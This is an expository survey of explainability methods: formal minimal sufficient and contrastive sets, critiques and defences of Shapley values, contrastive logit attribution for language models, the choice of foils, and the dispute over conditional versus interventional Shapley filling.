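Researchers in formal explainability, who use logic to prove statements about classifiers, apply minimality to the bare function. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, define two kinds of set for a classifier f and an actual input v:

- A set S of features is **sufficient** if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output. For every input x, if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then f(x) = f(v).
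- A set Y of features is **contrastive** if changing only those features can alter the output. Some input x has xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside Y and f(x) ≠ f(v).

A sufficient or contrastive set is minimal if removing any feature from it makes it lose that property. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Using minimal contrastive sets instead gives the same answer, because each minimal set of one kind shares a feature with every minimal set of the other kind, and removing any feature from it would break that overlap with at least one of them.

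| Applicant | Minimal sufficient sets | Minimal contrastive sets | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, bad credit (Alice) | {gender}, {credit} | {gender, credit} | Both |
| Woman, good credit | {gender} | {gender} | Gender |
| Man, bad credit | {credit} | {credit} | Credit |
| Man, good credit | {gender, credit} | {gender}, {credit} | Both |

When inputs do not affect one another and the model has no other variables, the minimal contrastive sets are exactly Halpern's actual causes. The minimal-set test improves on averaging in the case of the woman with good credit. With a man with bad credit as the baseline, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both gave her credit a score of +½. Under the minimal-set test, her credit is irrelevant because the bank would have rejected her whatever it was. For Alice, however, both features are relevant even though the bank never looked at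 her credit, because logical relevance depends only on the function.

Relevance also depends on every possible input, however strange. This works for a handful of yes-or-no features, but in a long prompt almost any word could change the answer if any other word can replace it. The test might therefore exclude very little unless the analyst restricts the replacements.

### An irrelevant feature with the highest Shapley value

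Marques-Silva and Huang used these definitions to criticize the Shapley value. Their example is a decision tree with four inputs, each 0 or 1. According to its truth table, the tree outputs 1 only if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of x₂, x₃ and x₄ is 1. For the actual input, (0, 0, 0, 0), it outputs 0.

Changing x₂, x₃ or x₄ alone makes the output 1, so each of them is a minimal contrastive set. As long as those three are 0, the output is 0 whatever x₁ is. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x₂, x₃, x₄}, and x₁ is irrelevant.

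To compute Shapley values, Marques-Silva and Huang define the value of a coalition as the average output when its members take their actual values and every combination of the other inputs is equally likely. Scoring x₁ then means comparing that average before and after fixing x₁ at 0:

| Inputs already fixed at 0 | Average output | Average output after also fixing x₁ at 0 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
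| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Any one of x₂, x₃, x₄ (three cases) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 each |
| Any two of them (three cases) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/12 each |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The weighted sum is 0.172. The scores of x₂, x₃ and x₄ are −0.120 each, so x₁, the irrelevant input, has the largest score. The last row of the table shows that x₁ had no effect in the actual case. The score of x₁ comes entirely from the other rows, where some of the other inputs are unknown and fixing x₁ at 0 makes an output of 1 more likely.

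The researchers then checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 99.67% of them, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero Shapley value for at least one input. That figure overstates how common the problem is, because a function counts if it fails on just one of its 16 possible inputs. Of the roughly one million combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature had a nonzero score in about 75%, outscored a relevant one in about 10%, and had the highest score in fewer than 0.2%. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, proved that such functions exist for any larger number of features.

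Defenders of the Shapley value can reply that the problem is the choice of value function. The null-player axiom guarantees a zero score only to an input that adds nothing to any coalition, and with averaged outputs x₁ adds something to seven of the eight coalitions it can join. If we instead give a coalition the value 1 when it is sufficient for the actual output and 0 otherwise, then in the example only coalitions containing x₂, x₃ and x₄ are worth 1, and the same Shapley formula gives those three inputs ⅓ each and x₁ zero. Adding features never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so the game is monotone for any classifier, and a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

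I find this reply correct as far as the formula goes.

It also concedes the critics' practical point, because SHAP, the most widely used tool for estimating Shapley values, averages outputs over the missing features. Marques-Silva and Huang similarly argue that the calculation in their own example counts some sets of features it should leave out.

Mothilal and colleagues looked for the same problem in classifiers trained on real data about income and credit. They took the features that SHAP and LIME (a method that fits a linear surrogate around one input) ranked highest, and searched for altered inputs that would change the prediction. They judged a feature unnecessary if changing it alone rarely changed the prediction, and insufficient if changing all the other features often did. The top-ranked features often failed both tests. On two of the three datasets, changing the features outside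 the top three produced more prediction-changing inputs than changing any of the top three did, although a larger group of features offers more ways to change a prediction.

### Computing every minimal cause

Finding actual causes takes a lot of computation. The analyst can change each variable, hold it at its actual value or let it follow its equation, so with n variables there are up to 3ⁿ combinations to check. That is 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 variables, and it would be about 10⁹⁵ for a prompt of 200 tokens.

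*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* describes an algorithm that avoids checking the combinations one by one. For each candidate set of causes, it leaves the roles of the other variables undecided and computes lower and upper bounds on the network's output over every way of assigning them. If the whole range preserves the prediction, the algorithm discards all those combinations at once. If the whole range changes the prediction, the candidate satisfies AC2. Otherwise, the algorithm assigns a role to one more variable and computes the bounds for both options. It tries small candidate sets first and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, which enforces AC3.

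The causal model in this work describes how the network's inputs affect one another, and the network is a fixed function of those inputs. In the study's main example, a network gives a loan applicant a default risk of 0.66, and the bank treats 0.5 or more as high risk. The applicant has a high income, high expenses and negative cash flow, with no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. Lowering the expenses reduces the risk to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause. Removing the negative cash flow alone does not bring the risk below 0.5, because under the causal model the applicant would then have unsecured exposure. Removing it while holding unsecured exposure at its actual value does bring the risk below 0.5, so negative cash flow is a second, separate cause.

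The researchers tested the algorithm on small networks they had trained on artificial data with yes-or-no inputs. It found every minimal cause within three minutes in all runs with up to 28 variables, while a brute-force search began to run out of time at 22. Of the 115 runs that finished, 68.7% had more than one minimal cause, so a method that returns a single explanation would have missed valid causes in most runs. Another 13.0% had exactly one minimal cause, and 18.3% had none because no permitted change moved the output by more than the 0.3 that the study required.

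The study also measured the effect of ignoring the links between inputs. Its case study used a network that flags households for a check on possible errors in their US food benefits, and a causal model based on the programme's regulations. Treating the inputs as independent raised the median number of causes per household from 23 to 50, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to the causal model. On the artificial data, the same simplification recovered only 33% of the true minimal causes. Changing the inputs in most of the reported sets would have changed the prediction, but those sets included inputs that weren't needed.

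Even the correct figure, 23 separate causes for a typical household, is hard to use. Minimality removes unnecessary members from each set, but it does not limit the number of sets or rank them.

### A graded score from sampling

Urbaniak and colleagues want a ranking, and they also object to the words "there is" in AC2, because they make one suitable choice of W enough for something to be a cause, however far-fetched the circumstances. They imagine someone who drops a lit match far from a gas station. The match happens to set fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station and burns it down. The definition treats this person the same as someone who drops a match beside the pump.

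An older measure, the degree of responsibility, grades causes by the size of the set. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other variables that must change before the outcome depends on the candidate. Under the bare rule, Alice's gender and credit get ½ each. Urbaniak and colleagues' own score, probabilistic causal impact, replaces "there is" with an average, which a computer estimates by repeating these steps:

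1. Draw random background conditions for the causal model.
2. Draw a set of variables to change, which must include the one under study, and a set to hold at their actual values.
3. Run the model twice, once with the first set at its actual values and once with alternative values.
4. Count the draw if the actual values reproduce the outcome and the alternatives prevent it.

A variable's score is proportional to the share of draws that count, with the same scaling factor for both of Alice's inputs. In one example, a less predictable bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men and rejects everyone it does not check. Officers also make occasional exceptions after a check. Holding the failed-check variable fixed in half of the draws gives Alice's gender a score of 0.263 and her credit 0.199. Never holding it fixed reverses the order, with 0.210 for gender and 0.240 for credit. An ordinary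 Shapley calculation also ranks her credit higher, at 0.174 against 0.107 for gender.

The score ranks gender first but does not exclude credit. Urbaniak and colleagues intend this, arguing that a cause forestalled by another should keep a residual share that reflects the chance it might have mattered, and this bank does check some women. Those checks explain only a small part of credit's 0.199, though. Two thirds of the equally likely choices of what to change include credit, and half of those also include gender. About nine tenths of credit's score, calculated from the published figures, comes from draws that change both. At the original bank, which never checks a woman's credit, the same settings would still give credit two thirds of gender's score. A hex on salt would score above zero for the same reason, because some draws would remove both the hex and the water.

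Urbaniak and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in a puzzle about a desert traveller with two enemies. One poisons the water in his canteen, the other empties it, and he dies of thirst. In a version where the poison is weak, the poisoner scores 1/8 and the other enemy 1/2, although they say that nothing the poisoner did could have killed this traveller. An analyst can reduce the problem by changing only one variable at a time, which their method allows. Alice's gender would then score about four times as high as her credit. But changing one variable at a time can miss joint causes such as the two arsonists' matches, so the analyst has to choose between scoring idle contributors too high and missing joint causes. Urbaniak and colleagues also give a procedure that reproduces Halpern's results by filtering out sets with unnecessary members.

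Sampling makes larger problems feasible. On a family of test problems with known answers, an exact search ran out of time at about 17 variables, while a simplified version of the score handled somewhere between 73 and 145 within an hour per problem size. It was right at least 85% of the time up to about 60 variables. Sampling can miss a cause that only a rare choice of W would reveal, and in the worst case finding that cause takes as much work as checking everything.

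### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

The result of the minimality test depends on which variables the causal model contains. In the salt example, if the model has a single variable for "hexed salt" and none for the hex alone, no set can include the salt without the hex, so minimality cannot exclude the hex.

The verdict on Alice depends on an equally small choice. Suppose an analyst describes the first bank with a variable for passing a credit check instead of failing one:

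passed check = male and good credit
loan = passed check

Every applicant gets the same decision as before. Alice did not pass a check, and holding that fact fixed guarantees her rejection. If that fact can vary, changing her gender alone still leads to a rejection, because a man with bad credit does not pass. Her gender is therefore no longer a cause by itself, but the pair of gender and credit is a cause again, as is the fact that she did not pass. The two descriptions differ only in what they imply about a man whom the bank has neither passed nor failed, and no such man ever applies.

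One response is to require that the equations match the procedure the bank runs. The first description is right if the bank's software approves every man who has no failed check on file, and the second is right if it approves everyone with a pass on file. Someone can settle this by reading the code. A neural network's code is a long series of multiplications and additions, and nothing in it corresponds to "failed a credit check" until a researcher decides which activations to treat as a variable. Researchers also disagree about whether an explanation should use internal variables at all.

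Causal models of the inputs raise a separate difficulty because they describe the world outside the network. The food-benefit study classified 14.9% of causes as spurious, which is right only if its model of how household circumstances affect one another is correct. Urbaniak and colleagues likewise assume that the analyst already has a causal model that fits the data, and they note that many mechanisms can fit the same data equally well.

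## Contrastive attribution: difference from a named alternative as the test

Mackie's minimal set for the house fire contained the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler, but the investigators reasonably blamed only the short circuit. Many houses contain flammable material, have no sprinkler and never burn, so those two facts don't explain why this house burned and the one next door did not.

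The contrast test builds on this habit. Someone who asks "why this?" usually means "why this rather than that?", and only something that favoured one over the other answers the question. Background conditions are hard to exclude by other means because they are real causes. Without flammable material there would have been no fire, so a removal test gives it full credit. A contrast excludes it without needing a cutoff, because both houses had it. The same reasoning excludes much of a language model's prompt, which only helps to make the next word grammatical and on topic, and does the same for thousands of other words.

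### The difference condition

Germund Hesslow argued in the 1980s that people pick one cause out of many by comparing cases. One of his examples is a mutation that gives fruit flies short wings at ordinary temperatures and nearly normal wings in warmer conditions. Whether the mutation or the temperature is the more important cause depends on the comparison. The mutation explains the short wings if we compare the flies with ones that lack it, and the temperature does if we compare them with mutant flies raised in the warmth.

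In a 1986 essay, David Lewis argued that we explain why P happened rather than Q by citing a part of P's causal history that would not have been part of Q's, had Q happened. His example was why he had visited Melbourne in 1979 rather than Oxford. Monash University, in Melbourne, had invited him. He also liked places with good philosophy and cool weather, but that liking would have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford too, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne instead.

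Peter Lipton objected in 1990 that this test accepts too many explanations. If both universities had invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would still not have belonged to the history of a trip to Oxford, but it would no longer explain why he chose Monash. Lipton proposed the difference condition, which says that to explain why P rather than Q, we must cite a cause of P and the absence of a corresponding event in the history of not-Q. Here the Oxford invitation is a corresponding event, so the explanation fails. The condition does not require a cause to be sufficient. Most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, a disease of the brain, but nobody develops it without syphilis. Syphilis therefore explains why Jones has paresis and Smith, who never had syphilis, does not.

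The condition starts from a cause of P, so it needs another test to identify the causes. Alice, who was rejected, differs from a man with good credit in both gender and credit, and the condition excludes her credit only if the analyst already knows that the bank never looked at it. Contrasting outputs cannot show this, because the bank has only two outputs. The score for rejecting minus the score for lending carries the same information as f, and every method gives Alice the same attribution scores as before, apart from their sign and scale.

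The comparison also breaks a rule of the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill made famous and which finds causes by comparing two cases. Under this rule, which Pietsch (2026) calls the homogeneity condition in *Words as Difference Makers*, the two cases must agree in every circumstance that might matter except the one under examination. Alice and the man with good credit differ in two circumstances, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two circumstances. Pietsch's main thesis is that language models learn by this logic during training, when they learn from varied text which words make a difference to the next one. In his example "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'", both "dog" and "German" are relevant to "Hund". Foils can separate their contributions, since "German" accounts for "Hund" rather than the French "chien", and "dog" accounts for "Hund"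 rather than "Katze", the German for cat.

### Subtracting one logit from another

For a language model, the alternative is usually another token the model could have written at the same position. The output metric is the logit of the token it wrote (the target) minus the logit of the alternative (the foil), and any attribution method can score the inputs against this metric. Gradient × input, Integrated Gradients, leave-one-out and the Shapley value are all linear in the metric, so an input's contrastive score is its score for the target minus its score for the foil, and equal contributions to both cancel.

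One example from research on this method is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which a model completes with "barking". The contributions in this table are invented.

| Words in the prompt | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can, you, the (together) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
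| dog | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| from | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total logit | 7.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The word "from" supplies half the logit of "barking", because a verb ending in "-ing" should follow it. It adds the same amount to the logits of "crying" and "walking", so it scores zero when "barking" is contrasted with either. "Dog" accounts for the whole preference for "barking" over "crying". "Stop" accounts for most of the preference over "walking", since people seldom want to stop a dog from walking. In each contrast, the logit of "barking" is 2 higher than that of the foil (the alternative verb), so the model considers "barking" e², or about 7.4, times as probable.

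The result would reverse with "bark" as the foil. If "from" contributed −1.0 to "bark" and every other word contributed the same amount to "bark" as to "barking", then "from" would score 5.0 and the other words zero. "From" would then account for the whole difference, although it is shared background in the first two questions.

Logit differences are also preferable because they exclude components that shift every logit equally. If a component adds 5 to every logit in the vocabulary, softmax returns the same probabilities as before, so the component has no effect on the model's choice. It still scores 5 when the metric is a single logit, but it scores zero when the metric is a logit difference.

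Log probability avoids this problem too, because it contains a contrast of its own. Its derivative with respect to any input is

∂ log p(t) = Σ p(j) · ∂[l(t) − l(j)], summing over all tokens j,

which is the average of the contrasts with every token, weighted by that token's probability. If the three verbs in the table were the only candidates and the contributions simply added up, "barking" would have a probability of 0.79 and the others 0.11 each. Gradient × input on the log probability would then give "dog" 0.27 and "stop" 0.16. An analyst who never names a foil therefore still uses one, a blend of all the rivals, and gets a blend of the two reasons.

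The subtraction is closer to Lewis's account than to Lipton's. Suppose one sentence in a prompt adds 3 to the logit of "Monash" and another adds 3 to the logit of "Oxford". Contributions cancel only when the same input supports both outputs, so the two sentences score +3 and −3, and the reader has to notice that these scores offset each other. Lipton would discard both sentences, as he discarded the two invitations, and look for something else that made the difference.

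### The preceding word, and the first tests

Contrastive scores for language models go back to Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. They had noticed that ordinary scores often name the word just before the prediction as the most influential one. That word does matter, since it rules out most of the vocabulary on grammatical grounds, but it cannot explain a choice among the words that remain. They adapted three existing methods by replacing the target's output with the difference between target and foil:

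- **Contrastive gradient norm** is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives of that difference with respect to a token's vector.
- **Contrastive gradient × input** multiplies those derivatives by the token's vector and adds up the products.
- **Contrastive erasure** sets the token's vector to zero and records how far the difference falls.

The last two equal the target's score minus the foil's, but the gradient norm does not. If a token's derivatives are (2, 1) for the target and (2, −1) for the foil, both L1 norms are 3 and subtracting them gives 0. The derivatives of target minus foil are (0, 2), which have an L1 norm of 2.

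To test the scores, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, only one of which is grammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The evidence is known in advance because only "Katherine" determines which pronoun is correct. They ranked the words of each sentence by score and averaged 1 divided by the rank of the first correct word, so a method that always ranks the evidence first gets 1. On sentences of this type, plain gradient × input for GPT-2 got 0.468, random scores got 0.718, and the contrastive version of gradient × input got 0.791.

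Their results also support the observation about the preceding word, at least for GPT-2. When the deciding word came directly before the prediction, as in "Phillip was lifting this mouse" rather than "mice", plain gradient × input got 0.984. With an adjective in between, as in "this upset child", it got 0.345, less than random scores did. A method that always points at the preceding word would produce this pattern. In GPT-Neo, a similar model from another developer, plain gradient × input got 0.419 and 0.358, so the tendency is not universal.

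The advantage of contrast depended on distance in the same way. The paper gives results for three scores on eleven types of sentence, or 33 comparisons for each model. In GPT-2, contrast improved the ranking in all 21 comparisons where the evidence lay at least two tokens back on average, and made it worse in 10 of the 12 where the evidence was usually the preceding token. Some of those losses don't count against contrast, because a method that always names the preceding word will sometimes be right by luck. But where "this" is the only word that favours "mouse" over "mice", a contrastive score ought to find it easily, and two of the three did worse than random scores. In GPT-Neo, contrast improved the ranking in 18 of the 33 comparisons, but in only three of the eleven that used gradient × input. Only erasure improved consistently, in nine of eleven comparisons for each model.

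Yin and Neubig then tested whether the scores help people. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw the beginning of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had favoured. The researchers chose the examples so that the model was right half the time. Over 4,000 guesses, the students guessed correctly 61.4% of the time without an explanation.

| Explanation | Ordinary version | Contrastive version |
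|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 64.0% | 65.6% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 64.6% |

In a statistical model that allowed for differences between students and word pairs, contrast raised students' accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050). When GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, students with contrastive explanations were right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Contrast had a larger effect on how often students called the explanations useful. That share rose most for erasure, from 46.5% to 64.9%.

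In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), Javier Ferrando and colleagues traced each word's contribution to the logits layer by layer. On contrastive examples, their scores matched the linguistic evidence better than gradient and erasure scores did. This supports the kind of test that Yin and Neubig used, but the study compares ways of scoring words, so it gives little evidence about whether contrast itself helps.

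In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Oliver Eberle and colleagues found that naming an alternative made little difference to which words counted as evidence for a label. They studied text classifiers, including one that infers a person's occupation from a short biography, and asked people to mark the words that justified a label, with and without a named alternative. The two sets of marks largely agreed, and so did the models' contrastive and ordinary scores. Both kinds of score matched the human marks equally well.

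The disagreement is smaller than it looks. A classifier with a few labels has little shared evidence for a contrast to remove, because most evidence for "nurse" is also evidence against the other occupations. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and most of the evidence for one plausible continuation also supports the others. The result still weakens the claim that people always explain by contrast.

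### Contrast on realistic failures

Grammar tests are short, and the researcher writes both the sentence and the foil. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* applied the test to mistakes that small Qwen3 models made on standard benchmarks for following instructions (IFEval), mathematics (MATH), programming (EvalPlus) and long tasks with software tools (GAIA2), where the input averaged about 12,000 tokens. For each mistake, the researchers asked why the model had written a wrong token instead of a right one, and used AttnLRP to divide the logit difference between the two among the input tokens.

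Most of the work went into finding the two tokens to contrast. Four language models proposed the first token at which an answer went wrong, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two agreed. The foil had to be a token that would have put the answer back on course if the model had written it instead. The researchers looked for one first among the model's own ten most likely tokens, then among those of a larger model from the same family, and finally by hand. They also required a logit difference above 1, which means the model gave the wrong token at least 2.7 times the probability of the foil.

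Most failures did not meet these conditions. The researchers kept 17% of the GAIA2 failures, about 20% of those from IFEval and EvalPlus, and 41% of those from MATH. The most common reason for dropping a case was that no single-token change would have corrected the answer, which ruled out about two thirds of the failures on IFEval and GAIA2. A contrast between two tokens does not suit answers that go wrong gradually, or that the model could not have completed correctly from any starting point.

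In 34 of 57 remaining cases, drawn from the three benchmarks with short inputs, the scores on the input tokens revealed the reason for the mistake. Most often, the model had given too little weight to something relevant. One prompt asked for a Japanese itinerary in the style of Shakespeare, without commas, and the smallest model began "In the land of thy golden halls" and then wrote a comma. With "and" as the foil, the word "commas" in the instruction did not count against the comma, though it clearly did in a larger model. The finding here is that the instruction had no effect when it should have had one. In other cases, the model gave too much weight to something irrelevant, such as an earlier piece of code that matched the wrong continuation.

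The researchers explained some of the 23 unexplained cases by following the scores through the model's layers. In one, the prompt told the model to repeat a request and then answer with names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, the model wrote "First", a word from the instructions, when it should have opened the brackets. The instruction about brackets had strongly negative scores and the earlier "First" had a strongly positive one, but the heatmap did not show why the model chose "First". The layer-by-layer scores showed that the two options were roughly level until the middle of the model, after which several late layers added more for "First".

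Contrastive attribution worked least well on mathematics, where many failures remained unexplained. In the first round of labelling, the annotators had explained failures to classify in 18 of 21 cases from IFEval but only 5 of 16 from MATH. In one case, a model computed 1.0175 to the 20th power, which is about 1.41, and wrote 1.40. The contrast is between the digits 0 and 1, which both depend on the same numbers in the prompt. A step in the calculation separates them, but the study's scores were too coarse to find it because they were added up over each whole internal state.

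These counts rest on people's judgment of whether a heatmap makes a mistake understandable. Two annotators at first agreed on the category in 71% of the IFEval cases and about half of the others. After discussing their definitions, they agreed on 88% of a set of programming cases. Better support came from a more objective check of 60 failures, in which the researchers masked tokens in order of their AttnLRP scores until the model no longer preferred the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens, compared with 3.7 when they used a plain gradient score. Contrastive scores can thus find inputs that drive a wrong choice, but the check did not include a version without a foil.

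### Who picks the foil

When a model fails a benchmark question, the right answer can serve as the foil, but ordinary questions rarely name a foil. When someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he replied that banks were where the money was. He had explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed them at all. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked "Why"*, open with this story and then measure how people infer the unstated foil.

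In one study, 200 people in the United States were given 15 short scenes, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of several alternatives, or foils, the questioner had in mind. A second group judged what could happen next before hearing what Sally did, a third judged which alternative was most similar to what she did, and a fourth judged what could have happened instead. The fourth group's answers matched the chosen foils best, with a correlation of 0.82, against 0.62 for the similarity judgments and 0.58 for the predictions. So people seem to work out the foil in hindsight, from what they think could have happened instead.

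The token with the second-highest probability reflects a language model's expectations, which may differ from the user's, though it looks like a natural default because the model might have written it instead. If the most probable token is "barking", the second could be "barks" or another verb with the same meaning, even when the user wasn't asking about either.

Language models can't yet reliably guess the user's foil either. Besch and Gerstenberg ran the same scenes on four models from 2025 or earlier. The model's most frequent choice matched the most frequent human choice in 12 of the 15 scenes for Llama-3.1-70B, 10 for GPT-5.2, and 6 and 5 for two smaller models. None of the four models' own judgments of what could have happened predicted its choice of foil better than a uniform guess.

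The exact foil matters less than its kind. Yin and Neubig computed explanations for common words against 10,000 possible foils and grouped the foils whose explanations looked alike. For the target "he", one group contained "she", "her" and "hers", and for a singular noun, one group contained many plural nouns. In the benchmark study, the researchers tried three further foils in each of 12 cases. On average, 7.5 of the ten highest-scoring tokens stayed the same, but all those foils corrected the same mistake. A foil of another kind can change the explanation completely, as "bark" did.

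The most serious objection is that a foil can remove the cause the user needs to know about. Suppose a patient's hospital file contains someone else's diagnosis by mistake, and a model recommends drug A. The wrong diagnosis adds 3 to the logits of both A and B, which treat the same disease, and a note about an allergy subtracts 2 from B. If the doctor asks why the model chose A over B, the diagnosis scores zero and the allergy note gets the entire score. That answer is correct, but it doesn't alert the doctor to the error. With "no treatment" as the foil, the diagnosis would score highest. Analysts can reduce the risk by trying several kinds of foil, and with gradient methods each one takes only another backward pass. But they have to think of the right kind, and a user who already suspected the diagnosis would have little need for the score.

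The cause has a foil as well. In the full form that Besch and Gerstenberg take from Lipton and others, an explanation says that E happened rather than E′ because of C rather than C′. The baseline in a gradient or removal method and the second prompt in activation patching both serve as C′. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) shows what can go wrong when researchers leave C′ vague. The study tests whether a model's explanation of its own answer draws on the cue that produced the answer. It requires the identity of the cue to influence the explanation beyond the influence of the answer and of the tokens the cue occupies. In the setting it tested, favourable attribution statistics were not enough to establish this without a control for specificity. For example, a component that any fluent sentence needs may matter greatly to the explanation whichever cue the prompt contains.

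### What the listener already knows

Some philosophers and psychologists would also require an explanation to tell its audience something new. The psychologist Denis Hilton treated explanation as a conversation. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) follows him in separating causal attribution, which assigns responsibility to causes, from explanation, which requires an exchange between two parties. The explainer should give as much information as the listener needs and keep to what is relevant, and the framework recommends contrast as one way to do both. The foil, or named alternative, then stands for what the listener expected.

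A listener brings more than expectations, though. *Behavior-Driven Explainability* (2026) uses a more general definition of explanation, for machines that explain themselves. The listener has a model M of how the system behaves and a set of beliefs B about the situation, and needs an explanation after observing something that M and B together do not account for. An explanation X is information that, added to B, makes the event follow. Suppose a self-driving car brakes suddenly for a pedestrian whom a parked van hid from the passenger. The passenger already knows that such cars brake for pedestrians, which belongs to M. "There was a pedestrian behind the van" is therefore an explanation for her, and "the car brakes for pedestrians" is not, though both are part of why the car stopped. For an engineer who saw the pedestrian on a monitor but did not expect the car to react, the second fact is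 the informative one.

This condition and the foil can select different inputs. The patient in the hospital example knows about his allergy but not that his file contains a stranger's diagnosis. The relevant input for him is therefore the diagnosis, which the contrast between the two drugs had excluded. A system that applied the condition would need a record of what each user believes, and it would give two users different lists for the same run.

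For attribution, then, it works better to use the listener's knowledge to shorten a finished list of causes than to decide what belongs on it. The allergy note lowered drug B's score whether or not the patient knew about it. Leaving the note out may make the explanation shorter for him, but it was not an idle contributor.

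## Whether an input the model never reads can matter

One form of the Shapley value gives credit to inputs the model never reads, even though such inputs don't seem to be causes of its output. Some researchers defend this form. They and their critics disagree about whether a score should describe the model's function, the data, or the world that produced the data.

### Half the credit for a copy

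Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, work through a very small example. A model computes f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and ignores x₂. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and in the data the two are always equal. To score them at (1, 1), the Shapley value needs the expected output when only some of the inputs are known, and there are two ways to fill in the rest:

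- **Conditional** filling draws the missing input from cases that match the known one. If x₂ is 1, then x₁ must be 1 too.
- **Interventional** filling draws the missing input from all the data, whatever the known one is. If x₂ is 1, x₁ is still 0 half the time.

| Known inputs | Expected output, conditional | Expected output, interventional |
|---|---|---|
| None | ½ | ½ |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1 | ½ |
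| Both | 1 | 1 |

With conditional filling, x₂ adds ½ if it comes before x₁ and nothing if it comes after, so its Shapley value is ¼. x₁ also gets ¼, so the unread copy receives half the credit. With interventional filling, x₂ adds nothing in either order, so its Shapley value is 0 and x₁ gets the whole ½.

The null-player axiom does not prevent x₂, which the model never reads, from getting a nonzero score. Under conditional filling, knowing x₂ raises the expected output, so x₂ is not a null player. If the inputs were independent, conditional and marginal filling would give the same scores.

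### Why the conditional score may be a causal mistake

Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's real features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. The two normally match, but an analyst can change a number without changing the person. How the real features affect one another may be unknown, but each number is a cause of the output, and changing one leaves the others unchanged. So when an analyst sets some of the numbers, the expected output is the model's average output over the usual joint distribution of the rest, which is interventional filling.

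Conditional filling gives the output we should expect after learning that x₂ is 1. Knowing x₂ reveals x₁, which produces the output, so x₂ gets credit for the effect of x₁. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) makes the same objection and rejects conditional filling whenever inputs are correlated.

The dispute began with SHAP, whose creators defined its scores with conditional filling but used interventional filling in their software as an easier approximation. Other researchers then tried to approximate conditional filling more accurately. Janzing and colleagues argue that interventional filling was correct from the start.

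They also compared the two on linear models, where they took an input's true contribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the average. The interventional scores were much closer to this value. But the test is circular, because for a linear model that product is the interventional Shapley value, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues point out in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020).

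Chen and colleagues ran a more informative experiment on data from LendingClub, a lending site. They trained a model to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by interventional scores and by conditional scores. Starting from the top of each ranking, they replaced up to ten features with their average values. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk of default far more, because the conditional ranking gave credit to features with little or no effect on the model. A rejected applicant who wants to know what the lender's model responded to should therefore get interventional scores.

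### Inputs that could not occur

Interventional filling breaks the correlations in the data, so it runs the model on combinations that never occur. Frye, Rowat and Feige's *Asymmetric Shapley values* gives an example from census records, where the method can combine "never married" from one person with "husband" from another. The training data contains no such person, so the model's output may be arbitrary.

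Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, measured the harm on artificial data with 20 features. In 99% of cases, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features followed the opposite value. A detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly, and the researchers counted an explanation of an outlier as correct if those five features had the five highest scores. Interventional explanations were wrong about a quarter of the time with little noise and two thirds of the time with the most, while conditional explanations were wrong much less often. Combining features from different cases had turned ordinary data into outliers, so the interventional scores partly described the detector's response to cases the method had created.

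The same weakness lets a developer hide what a model depends on. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two networks agreed on 98.5% of the data. The interventional score for sex fell to zero, while the conditional scores for the two networks stayed similar. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes a more extreme case, in which models used only a sensitive feature, such as race, for realistic inputs. Changing how these models behaved on unrealistic inputs reduced the feature's interventional score to zero.

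When one input copies the other, a model that returns x₁ and one that returns x₂ give the same output for every case in the data. Conditional scores are also the same for both models, ¼ for each input, while interventional scores give all the credit to whichever input the model reads. If the two inputs will always match, this difference doesn't matter in practice. But if a sensor fails or someone enters one input incorrectly, the models will give different answers, and only the interventional scores show which model will be affected.

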